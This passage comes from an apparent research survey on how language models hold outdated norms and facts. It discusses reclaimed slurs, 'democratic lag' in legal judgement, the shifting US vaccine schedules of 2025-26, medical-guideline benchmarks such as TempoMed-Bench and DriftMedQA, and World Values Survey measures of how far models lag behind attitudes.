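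The distinction affects the remedy. A model with an outdated norm needs information that did not exist when its developers trained it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's developers could have included the new equation in its training data, and probably did, but older text or something else in training seems to have outweighed it. A later training cutoff alone may not fix this kind of error.

### A slur that its targets reclaim

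Suppose a website uses a language model to moderate posts, and the model removes every post that contains a certain slur. After the model's training cutoff, the people the slur targeted begin to use it proudly for themselves. Let S be their judgement of which posts insult them.

Whether the norm is outdated depends on how it is stated. If the norm is "remove posts containing this word", it met S at the cutoff but no longer does, so it is outdated. If the norm is "remove insults", then the model, like the forum moderator described earlier, has a sound norm but an outdated understanding of the word. The test for outdated facts can distinguish these cases. The auditor tells the model that many people now use the word to describe themselves, and that the writer of this post is one of them. If the model then allows the post, its facts were outdated; if it still removes the post, its norm is probably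 outdated. A hate-speech test that recorded only whether the model removed the post would not show this difference.

A chatbot's norm of treating "queer" as a slur in every context does not meet the definition of outdated, because LGBT+ people had reclaimed the word well before anyone trained a chatbot. The chatbot was wrong from the start, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was with the race multiplier.

While a group is still reclaiming a word, S may not yield a single answer, because some members may use the word happily while others still find it hurtful. Nobody can say whether the model's norm is outdated until someone decides whose judgement counts, or how many people have to agree.

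### Reasonable conduct and "democratic lag"

Courts often ask what a reasonable person would do or understand, and judges usually have to answer from intuition. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes that judges consult language models as a rough guide to what ordinary people think. Arbel repeated three published experiments on legal judgement with models in place of people, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In an experiment on carelessness, human participants cared much more about whether most people took a precaution than about what it cost. The models showed the same pattern, even though legal textbooks emphasise costs and benefits.

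Arbel also warns that this use of models risks "democratic lag", in which a model reflects what an earlier majority thought reasonable, not what most people think now. Arbel asks whether a court in 2025 should rely on a model trained before the #MeToo movement or the pandemic. The experiment on carelessness makes the worry more specific, because if a model judges conduct largely by what most people do, its judgements will become outdated when common practice changes.

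Suppose most people thought going to work with a bad cough was acceptable in 2019 and think it careless now. If the standard is what ordinary people consider reasonable, a model trained in 2019 that still calls it acceptable has an outdated norm. But some legal tests ask what people ought to do, whatever most of them think. One such test, the Hand formula, requires a precaution if its burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A change in opinion does not alter that formula, so if the model is now wrong by it, the model's facts about the risk of infection are probably outdated. Arbel treats negligence as a mixture of both kinds of standard, so a court would have to decide how much a change in public opinion should count.

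Arbel argues that democratic lag occurs but does not measure it. A gap between a model's answers and a current survey would not be enough to show lag. The models in Arbel's experiments usually got the direction of an effect right but often exaggerated or understated its size, and such errors could produce a gap even if attitudes had stayed the same. It would be better evidence if a model's answers matched a survey from its training period more closely than a recent one.

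Arbel suggests limiting the lag by labelling a model's answers with its training cutoff, retraining it regularly for some uses, and not using it where attitudes are changing quickly. Alternatives to a model, such as surveys, can also be out of date. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey that was 25 years old.

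## Which standard a model's norms should be kept current with

Clinicians check a risk model against what happened to patients, but no such outcome can settle whether a norm is right. Some norms do depend on predictions. Advice to vaccinate a child depends partly on how many infections the vaccine will prevent, and researchers can check that number. They would still have to judge how much preventing those infections matters compared with other concerns, such as leaving the choice to parents.

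Keeping a norm current therefore requires a substitute for the outcome. The main candidates are what most people now think, what official or professional bodies now advise, what the model's developer has written down, and what people would conclude after careful reflection. On many questions all four give the same answer, so the choice matters only for the rest.

### Four substitutes for an outcome

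Majority opinion appeals as a democratic standard because each person's view counts equally and no expert or company picks the answer. Researchers usually measure it with surveys. The World Values Survey has run seven waves since 1981 and repeats many of its questions, so it can show roughly when a country's attitudes changed. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compare models with this survey and assume that the average of human opinion is the ideal target.

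However, if almost everyone in one country approves of a practice and almost everyone in another condemns it, a model that matches the average of the two is wrong about both. Surveys also ask general questions, while people ask chatbots about particular situations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses two datasets that come closer to those situations. The Commonsense Norm Bank holds about 1.7 million judgements of everyday conduct from paid volunteers, and its makers describe it as a record of what those people thought, not as a guide to what a model should do. For the other dataset, ETHICS, English speakers in three countries judged short scenarios, and its makers discarded the scenarios on which too few judges agreed. This gives a cleaner test, but people probably disagree most about norms that are changing, so the method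 tends to remove the cases an auditor most needs.

Official and professional guidance comes from governments, courts and bodies such as medical societies. It is the easiest standard to check, because the documents are dated and an auditor can compare a model's answer with the current edition. It worked well for the kidney equation, where the auditor could say which American recommendation applied in which year. But people also ask chatbots many personal questions that no official body publishes guidance on, such as whether to forgive a brother who missed a wedding. Guidance can also lag behind the evidence, and a new government can change it for political reasons. When two respected bodies disagree, the auditor has to pick one.

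The developer writes its own specification for the model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and people or another model grade the model's answers against it. This is the right check for whether training worked, because it compares what the model does with what its developer intended. However, it can't detect an outdated rule. If a 2024 specification and a model trained on it both treat a reclaimed word as an insult, the model passes. The company can also make a failing model pass by rewriting the specification, and most users had no say in its contents. A specification can avoid some of these problems by referring to another standard, for example by requiring the model to follow current national medical guidance. It then records which standard the company chose, which is useful to know, but the reasons for that choice have to come from somewhere else.

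The judgement people would reach after reflection is mainly a philosophers' standard. John Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Unlike the other three standards, this one allows that the public, the experts and the company could all be wrong at once. It is hard to measure because the reflection hasn't taken place. Deliberative polls offer a rough approximation. The organisers survey a random group of people, give them balanced briefings and time to discuss the issue, and then survey them again. This takes days and covers only a few questions, and the result may depend on who wrote the briefings.

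A language model might do some of the reflecting instead. Alizadeh and colleagues tried something loosely similar with four models that had received only pretraining. The models had to label moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", as true or false. A search procedure then looked for a set of labels that were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. They report that, on a sample from the Norm Bank, these labels matched the human judgements at least 81% of the time for every model. But consistency is only part of reflection, and a model trained on the books of 1850 could also produce a consistent set of labels. The test would also have marked a model wrong if it had reasoned its way to a better view than the volunteers held.

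### The argument for tracking present norms

The case for keeping a model in step with the people who use it has three premises:

1. Norms change.
2. A model that does not change with them imposes the norms of the past on people living now.
3. People living now have authority over the norms of their own time.

The conclusion is that developers should update models to match present norms.

The first premise can mean that attitudes change, which few people would deny, or that what is right changes. For conventions, the two are the same. If nearly everyone in an office comes to prefer first names, using them becomes polite. But they differ for cruelty, since few people today think that flogging sailors was acceptable until a majority began to object to it. A change in attitudes is therefore a much better reason to update a model's manners than to update its view of flogging.

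Whether an old model "imposes" anything, as the second premise states, depends on its job. A model that deletes posts or rejects job applications does, because the people affected can't ignore its decisions. A model that only gives advice is more like an old etiquette book, which readers can ignore, though a popular chatbot probably has more influence than an old book. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which conversations with opinionated models markedly changed what users believed. The premise also counts against the conclusion, because a model updated to match the majority would still impose the majority's norms on people who reject them.

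The third premise is the most doubtful, because attitudes can become harsher. Suppose 70% of people in a country think in 2026 that refugee children should attend ordinary schools, but only 30% think so in 2031. That year, a model trained in 2026 advises a head teacher to admit a refugee child. Its norm is outdated relative to public opinion, so the argument implies that its developer should train it to advise turning the child away.

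A defender of the argument could accept this result, saying that citizens should decide such things and a software company should not overrule them. This reply has some merit, because a company that can preserve a kind norm against public opinion could also preserve an unkind one. Most people would probably prefer to limit the premise so that the public has authority over norms only within bounds set by basic rights, which protects the child. But the developer is then using two standards, a survey and a list of rights, and somebody has to write the list. The list may also become outdated, as many older lists of rights did because they left out women.

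A reform that most people do not yet support raises the opposite problem. Suppose 20% of the public think prisoners should be able to vote, and twenty years later 70% do. A model that follows the majority would advise against the reform for most of that time, then reverse its advice at the first update after support passed 50%. It would not have helped the people whose arguments won over the public, and it might have made their work harder.

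Matching the whole spread of opinion, as the defender might propose, works when someone asks what people think. Early on, the model would report that one person in five supports votes for prisoners. This doesn't help when the model has to choose one action, such as recommending a policy or removing a post. If it supported the reform in a fifth of conversations, it would match the spread exactly, but two people with the same question could get opposite advice by chance.

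Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. Authority over norms would entitle people to decide how their models behave, and they might want a model that sometimes disagrees with them, just as many patients want a doctor who will tell them to stop smoking. The premises better support the weaker conclusion that developers should not leave an old norm in place through neglect, and that people living now should have some way to correct it. For names, manners and similar conventions, that will usually mean matching current usage, especially that of the group concerned. When a norm protects some people from others, a fall in public support is a good reason to review the norm, but not enough reason to drop it.

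### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

Qiu and colleagues also worry about models that fall behind, but they argue that merely following people's values tends to reinforce the status quo. They want models to learn how moral views improved in the past, with the abolition of slavery as the standard example, and use those patterns to anticipate further improvement. They call this progress alignment, and their ProgressGym is a collection of data, models and tests for it.

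The researchers could not survey people from past centuries, so they trained language models to stand in for them. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, then gave two sizes of the Llama 3 model extra training on the text of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, which produced 18 historical models. In a final round of training, the models learned to answer questions from conversations chosen to be free of moral content. The researchers wrote or adapted 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and views of the world, and condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers. They compared two models by the cosine similarity of these numbers, which is 1 when the two sets have the same proportions and lower when they differ.

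The tests move through history one century at a time. At each step an AI system questions that century's stand-in and adjusts its own values in response. There are three tasks:

- **Following.** The system scores well if its values are close to those of the current century's stand-in.
- **Predicting.** The system receives the same kind of information, but scores well if its values are close to those of later centuries.
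- **Co-evolving.** The researchers also train the stand-in on the system's output, so that each influences the other. The score depends on how close the stand-in's values come to those of later centuries in the historical record.

For the predicting task, the system's score at each step is:

score = Σₘ max over k ≥ m of similarity(system, century k)

The score is the sum, over every century *m*, of the system's highest similarity to any century from *m* onwards. If there were only three centuries, a system identical to the third would score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, because every term's maximum is taken over a range that includes the third century. A system identical to the first century, with a similarity of 0.8 to the second and 0.6 to the third, would score 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4.

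The best score therefore always goes to a system that matches the last century in the data. This gives some protection against temporary setbacks, since matching a cruel century in the middle of the series earns less than matching the final one. But this scoring treats the final century's values as the best. If the data ended in the imaginary country's harsh year of 2031, the formula would reward a system for predicting that people would turn against refugee children. The test also cannot show whether a system has found a moral mistake that people still make today, although Qiu and colleagues cite such blind spots as one reason for concern. A system could extend the historical pattern beyond 2022, but there would be no later text to check it against.

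The stand-ins learned from surviving books, laws and newspapers, overwhelmingly in English, so they reflect peasants and slaves far less well than people who could write and get published. They also started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so the thirteenth-century model probably kept some modern attitudes.

Qiu and colleagues offer two simple kinds of method for others to improve on. Lifelong methods keep updating the system as values change, and extrapolative methods project the trend forward. The researchers also suggest relying less on history and having AI systems help people reason about moral philosophy, which would bring their work closer to the standard of reflection. Qiu later led *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the study of chatbot conversations described earlier.

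### Two vaccine schedules for American children

Recent American advice on childhood vaccines shows how far the standards can diverge. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the federal schedule, normally after a vote by a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the panel and began appointing replacements. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) describes how the CDC then adopted several of the new panel's votes. As a result, in late 2025 the CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn and left the decision to the family and a doctor if the mother had tested negative for the virus.

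On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further, this time without consulting the panel. It cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, as Mosbergen (2026) reports in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*. The six it removed protect against COVID-19, flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus and the respiratory virus RSV. The government's assessment focused on other countries' schedules, public trust and vaccine safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026).

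The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main society of American children's doctors, published a separate schedule three weeks later. In *AAP Releases Recommended Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule for 2026*, it continued to recommend routine protection against hepatitis B, flu, RSV and the other diseases that the CDC had dropped, except COVID-19, for which it recommends vaccinating all children aged 6 to 23 months. More than 230 organisations supported the AAP's schedule, according to CHEST's *Statement of support for AAP's immunization schedule* (2026). KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026) counted 28 states, including Washington, DC, that had announced by 20 January that they would not follow at least some of the new federal advice. Most chose to follow the AAP.

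On 16 March a federal judge suspended the January schedule and the new panel's votes, and blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. The government appealed only the block on the appointees, and the appeals court heard the case on 6 October. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that the panel had not met since the ruling. President Trump had signed an executive order in August calling for similar cuts to the schedule, but a legal scholar told Mosbergen that such an order cannot change it. In early December 2026 the litigation was continuing and the older federal recommendations still applied. The CDC and the AAP therefore agree again about hepatitis B vaccination at birth, but they still differ on COVID-19, where the federal schedule leaves the decision about healthy children to families and their doctors.

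Parents' behaviour began to change over two years before the panel changed its advice. *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (Masters, 2026) discusses an analysis of more than 1.3 million infants in which vaccination within a day of birth began to fall in mid-2023. *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that about a third of newborns went without the birth dose in the first half of 2026.

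Part of the dispute is factual. The ABC News article *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* describes a computer simulation of 3.6 million babies whose mothers had tested negative. In the simulation, leaving the decision to parents and doctors led to 83% more chronic infections over 20 years than vaccinating every newborn, and delaying the first dose to two months led to 19% more. Later infection records could show whether these estimates are right, but not how many infections would justify recommending the vaccine to every family.

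Suppose a pregnant woman who has tested negative for hepatitis B asks a chatbot whether her baby should have the vaccine at birth. The answer depends on which standard the chatbot follows and, if it follows federal guidance, on the month in which she asks.

| Standard | Answer in February 2026 | Answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Probably yes, if what most parents do reflects what they think | Probably yes, on the same assumption |
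| Federal guidance | Decide with your doctor | Yes |
| AAP guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's specification | Depends on whose guidance it tells the model to follow, or whether it tells the model to present both | Yes if it refers to either body |
| Judgement after reflection | Unknown, but probably yes for people who accept the simulation and care most about preventing infection | The same |

In February a chatbot could have avoided taking sides by reporting both positions and naming the body behind each. That would have been accurate, and enough for many questions. But treating the two bodies as equals is also a choice, and a woman who wants to know what to do may follow whichever recommendation comes first.

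The case also shows that updating a model quickly can make matters worse. A model trained in mid-2025 would have learned to recommend the vaccine for every newborn. That norm became outdated relative to federal guidance when the CDC changed its advice, then became current again in March 2026, although the model had not changed. It matched the AAP's guidance throughout. A developer that retrained the model in February to match the new federal schedule would have had an outdated model within weeks.

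## Superseded medical recommendations in language models

Researchers have used revised medical guidelines to test whether language models are outdated. Like recommendations on childhood vaccines, each recommendation in these guidelines is partly a norm, because it weighs benefits against harms and costs. GRADE is a common method for writing guidelines. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels using it should state the values and preferences behind their recommendations. They should recommend a treatment strongly when its desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditionally when the balance is less clear.

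In 2025 the American guideline for mildly raised blood pressure adopted a new risk calculator and lowered the ten-year cardiovascular risk at which doctors should start drug treatment from 10% to 7.5%. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, describe a man of 57 whose estimated risk is almost the same on the old calculator (8.1%) and the new one (8.4%). The old guideline advised only a healthier lifestyle for him, but the new one adds a drug. Treatment thresholds also differ between countries. For a woman of 46 with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year risk of 4.5%, American guidance recommends a statin, but British guidance does not routinely offer one.

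Other revisions respond to a new trial while the panel's values stay the same. Most of the tests described here include both kinds of revision, so their scores measure outdated medical advice in general, not just outdated norms.

### Telling an old answer from a wrong one

A model that gives the wrong recommendation may have learned an old guideline, or it may be guessing. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, designed a test called TempoMed-Bench that helps distinguish the two. They gathered successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, then used language models to find the differences and turn them into 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two plausible answers that match neither, and "I don't know". The table gives results for four of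 the 14 models tested.

| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Either of the other two wrong answers | Don't know, or no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 picked the superseded answer about five times as often as the two unrelated answers combined. If it had guessed at random whenever it didn't know the current advice, it would have picked the unrelated answers about twice as often as the superseded one. This suggests that GPT-5 had learned the old advice, although an answer that a medical society once endorsed may also look more plausible than one written to be wrong.

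An earlier test, MedChangeQA, gives weaker evidence than its headline figures suggest. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes built it for *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) from the reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that pools the existing studies on a medical question and often updates the result. They found 512 questions on which the conclusion had changed. A 2011 review, for example, found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 edition concluded that they may, although the benefit may be small and resistant bacteria are a risk. Eight models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and 32% to 41% of their answers, depending on the model, matched the outdated conclusion.

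However, a model choosing at random among three labels would pick the outdated one a third of the time. The models' explanations are more informative. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong label. Cochrane's verdicts also concern what the evidence shows, not what a doctor should do, so MedChangeQA mainly tests for outdated facts.

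### Agreeing with both versions

A model that recognises good advice may still accept bad advice. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 recommendations from the HIV and diabetes guidelines current in February 2025 and wrote an incompatible, supposedly outdated version of each. They used language models to turn these pairs into DriftMedQA, a test of 4,290 patient scenarios, some of which included a distraction such as the patient's own mistaken diagnosis.

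GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the outdated version only 40% of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 28%. The much smaller Ministral-8B rejected outdated advice 80% of the time, the highest rate of the seven models. GPT-4o had the best overall score, 0.65, on a scale where a model that agreed with everything would score 0.5.

These results do not show that the models had learned old guidelines. Wu and colleagues invented the outdated advice, so some of it may never have appeared in any guideline, and a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would produce the same results. Guan and colleagues found signs of such a tendency when they asked five models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, agreed with both recommendations for every year in 53% of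 cases. GPT-5 did not show this tendency, but it switched from the old advice to the new at the right year in only 4% of cases, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78%.

Wu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Retrieval gives the model relevant guideline text before it answers, and preference tuning trains the model to prefer the current advice to the outdated version. They measured how often each model's judgements of the two versions conflicted.

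For Llama-3-8B, this conflict ratio was initially 0.45. Retrieval alone raised it to 0.70, tuning alone lowered it to 0.43, and the two together lowered it to 0.26. Ministral-8B's ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.40 with retrieval alone and fell to 0.10 with both. Retrieval made every model better at endorsing current advice but made these two worse at rejecting outdated advice. Wu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text can make a model more likely to approve a recommendation if the text does not sufficiently emphasize the detail that makes the recommendation wrong.

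Combining retrieval with fine-tuning worked best for every model tested, but the conditions were favourable. The retrieval system's library held an exact match for every recommendation in the test, and a tuned model could memorise the same fixed set. A hospital's library would have gaps, and the system might retrieve an old edition.

### Why a recent cutoff is not enough

The simplest explanation for an outdated answer is that the model's training data ended before the advice changed. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, supports this explanation. It tested models on 363 questions about treatment advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 editions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guidelines. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, whose training data ended before the newer edition, did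 significantly worse than later models. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B all scored over 90%. The study attributes the difference to newer data rather than larger size, but the later models were also better in many other ways, so comparing them with older ones cannot isolate the effect of newer data.

*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, a small study of hepatitis B, avoided this problem by using only GPT-4. The researchers questioned it a few days after the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guideline in 2024. They wrote five patient cases for which the two editions recommended different treatment, and seven physicians judged the answers. Agreement with the new guideline was 51% when GPT-4 relied on its training and 91% when the researchers supplied the new text. GPT-4 could not have learned the new guideline in training because it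 did not yet exist. Its wrong answers would be outdated in the strict sense defined earlier if they correctly followed the 2015 edition.

Guan and colleagues' results are harder to explain by the cutoff alone. They grouped questions by the year of the current guideline and found that accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Models made many mistakes about advice published well before their training data ended. They also got some later advice right, perhaps because the underlying trials had already appeared or because the other options looked less sensible. The COVID-19 study may have found a sharper change because the pandemic quickly generated a vast amount of text about one disease.

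Guan and colleagues suggest that new advice appears in less of the training text than established advice does. Vladika and colleagues found evidence for this when they searched the published training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for the titles of Cochrane reviews. Older reviews generally appeared more often than newer ones, because people had had longer to cite and discuss them. But the researchers did not test whether reviews mentioned more often were more likely to lead to outdated answers, and OLMo 2 gave the lowest share of outdated answers of the eight models, at 32%.

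Language models seem to learn both the old and new versions of a guideline but often fail to match each version to its year. When Guan and colleagues named the year of a superseded guideline and asked what it had recommended, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. If old advice dominated, the models should have done well on these questions. If they instead learn both versions and confuse the dates, they should be most accurate on advice that has stood unchanged for a long time. When a guideline changes, models usually give the new version but sometimes give the old one, as may have happened with the race multiplier in kidney estimates. This explanation is an inference from the models' answers, since none of these studies examined how the weights store either version.

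Access to current sources does not fully solve the problem. With one set of search tools, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, but with another it fell to 76.6%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the tools found the right guideline along with other documents that appeared to conflict with it.

### Knowing a recommendation without following it

Patients benefit from a recommendation only if the model applies it to their case. Tan, Dai and colleagues built CPGBench to test whether models do this, and described it in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026). They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025, and for each one generated a medical conversation in which someone applied it correctly. In one task, a model had to identify the recommendation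 and name its source. In the other, the researchers removed the correct reply and the model had to continue the conversation. 56 clinicians checked samples of the material and the automatic scoring.

The eight models identified between 71% and 90% of the recommendations but followed only 22% to 63%. They named the right guideline at most 30% of the time. Llama-3-8B and GPT-5 each identified 79% of the recommendations, but Llama followed 22% and GPT-5 followed 63%. Some of this gap is to be expected, because recognising advice in a finished conversation is easier than producing it. CPGBench doesn't show how many failures involved outdated advice, because it counts omitting a blood test and recommending a withdrawn drug as the same kind of failure.

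In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models an old recommendation along with evidence from the newer guideline and asked for an updated version. The test covers 1,709 revisions from the guideline series that Guan and colleagues assembled. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of 14 models, reflected the direction of the change 98% of the time, but included every clinically important part of it only 78% of the time. The figures for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, were 91% and 59%.

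Most of the incomplete answers left out or misstated part of the new recommendation, such as which patients it applied to, without repeating old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers wrongly kept superseded advice. An instruction to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% but did not measurably increase the share of complete answers.

Models repeated old advice most often, in 10.7% of answers, when a panel had changed how strongly it recommended something or how certain it was. The rate was 3.0% when the panel had added a recommendation, though an addition leaves little old advice to repeat. Changes in strength are among the closest in these data to a changed norm, because the panel may judge the same treatment differently. But new evidence can also change that judgement, and Zeng and colleagues did not separate changes due to evidence from changes due to norms.

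### Newer models and outdated tests

Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the most recent of these tests in November 2026. They compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ Best Practice, an online reference for doctors, and wrote 630 patient scenarios about advice that had changed. Seven Gemini models, the newest being Gemini 3.8 Flash, followed the updated advice 70.9% of the time on average. The same models averaged about 77% on a general set of 3,200 scenarios, which was scored slightly differently.

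Web search raised the score on updated advice by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the new text raised it by 15. When the researchers supplied the old text instead, every model did worse than it had with no text. A hospital that forgets to update its library could therefore cause a fairly current model to give outdated advice.

Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, which may have favoured models of the same family. The researchers tested only Google's smaller, faster models, though they used the stronger Gemini 4 Argon to pick out examples. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are the newest models tested in any of these studies, so it is still unknown how far the strongest models of late 2026 lag behind medical guidance.

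Tests can become outdated too. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) rechecked MedGUIDE, an older set of cancer questions. It found that 92.2% of the questions on the main type of liver cancer still agreed with current guidelines, but only 43.8% of those on the most common type of lung cancer did. The researchers then trained a small model on recent guidelines. Its accuracy on current lung cancer cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4%, but its score on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2% because the old test marked up-to-date answers as wrong. CPGBench may have the same weakness, because some of its guidelines date from 2015.

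### From wrong answers to harmed patients

Outdated medical advice can kill patients. Wu and colleagues give the example of intensive glucose control in critically ill patients, which doctors adopted on early evidence before a large trial found that it increased deaths. But none of these tests measured harm to patients, and wrong answers on a test are a poor predictor of harm. Doctors sometimes have good reason to depart from a guideline, for instance when a patient has several diseases. Two surgeons who reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers for Zeng and colleagues judged 144 to be incomplete, but only 61 of those 144 to be clinically incorrect.

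Better advice may not improve patients' outcomes. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial of an AI system in primary care that improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days. To measure the harm from outdated advice, researchers would need to record which recommendations a model gave, whether doctors acted on them and what happened to the patients.

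## How far language models lag behind changing social attitudes

Unlike medical guidelines, a country's attitudes are not published in dated editions, so researchers have to rely on repeated surveys to track them. In autumn 2026, two research teams used such surveys to test whether language models keep up with changing attitudes.

### Forty countries on a map of values

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus against the World Values Survey. It covered 40 countries that had each taken part in the survey at least three times between about 1999 and 2023.

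Their ten indicators included the importance of God in people's lives, national pride, trust in other people, and whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified. The researchers asked the model to estimate what share of a country's adults would choose each answer, not to give its own opinion. They repeated every question ten times and averaged the estimates.

They then converted the people's and models' answers into positions on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, trust and political participation. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

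When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen), so the models had learned a lot about how countries differ.

### Measuring the lag

To estimate the lag, Daryani and colleagues used the prompt that named a country but no year, and found which of that country's surveys was closest to the model's answer. The lag is the number of years between that survey and the latest one. For example, the United States was surveyed in 1999, 2006, 2011 and 2017, so a model whose answer was closest to the 2011 results would have a lag of six years. They left out four countries whose attitudes had barely changed.

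| Model | Mean lag | Median lag | Countries where the latest survey was closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 0 years | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 0 years | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 5.5 years | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 36% |

For most countries Gemini and Qwen showed no lag, and long lags in the others raised their averages.

The method exaggerates the lag in one respect. An imprecise model will sometimes match an old survey but can never match a future one, so the measured lag can't be negative. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of about eight years and would pick the latest survey about 30% of the time. Claude's figures are only slightly better than that, although its answers about countries were far from random. Attitudes usually moved so little between surveys that a small error could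 decide which survey was closest. On average, Claude's answers were 0.180 units from the latest survey and 0.184 from the one before.

Some of the errors are also in the opposite direction to those a lag would cause. Most countries moved towards self-expression over the period, so a model relying on outdated information should place them too low on that axis, but Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them too high. On the other axis, Claude, Gemini and GPT rated countries as slightly too traditional, which is consistent with a lag.

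In another respect the method understates the lag, because each country's latest survey dates from between 2017 and 2023. An answer that fits American attitudes in 2011 is six years behind the 2017 survey but 15 years behind 2026. Even a lag of zero means only that the answer fits the 2017 survey better than the 2011 one. Only a newer survey could show whether the answer matches today's attitudes or those of 2017.

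All four models are recent enough that their training data very probably included text written after these surveys. If one of them still describes America as it was in 2011, its description was already old at its training cutoff, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's race multiplier. A model that lags in this way is therefore not necessarily outdated in the strict sense.

### Movement over two decades

Daryani and colleagues also asked the models about each country in each year it was surveyed, to see whether the models' answers changed as people's attitudes did. The answers moved in roughly the right direction for 83% to 92% of countries, depending on the model, but they moved too little. In the ten countries where attitudes had moved in a clear direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, the median share of the real change that appeared in a model's answers was 45% for Claude, 56% for Gemini, 58%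 for GPT and 68% for Qwen.

Nearly every country moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right for most countries by always predicting that a society becomes more liberal. The models may partly do this. In the four countries where attitudes had barely moved, every model showed more change than the surveys did, though four countries are too few to prove it.

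A shuffling test gives better evidence. The researchers compared the change a model described for one period, such as 2005 to 2012, with the real change in another, such as 2012 to 2017. If a model has learned when attitudes changed, this mismatch should lower its score. Gemini's score fell in every version of the test, while Qwen's did not fall significantly in any. Results for Claude and GPT were mixed.

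In India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, attitudes moved one way and then reversed. Daryani and colleagues counted a model as reproducing a reversal if its path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and country passed: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned sharply at the right time but covered only 19% of the real distance. A model with this weakness could keep describing a society as increasingly tolerant after it had started to become less tolerant.

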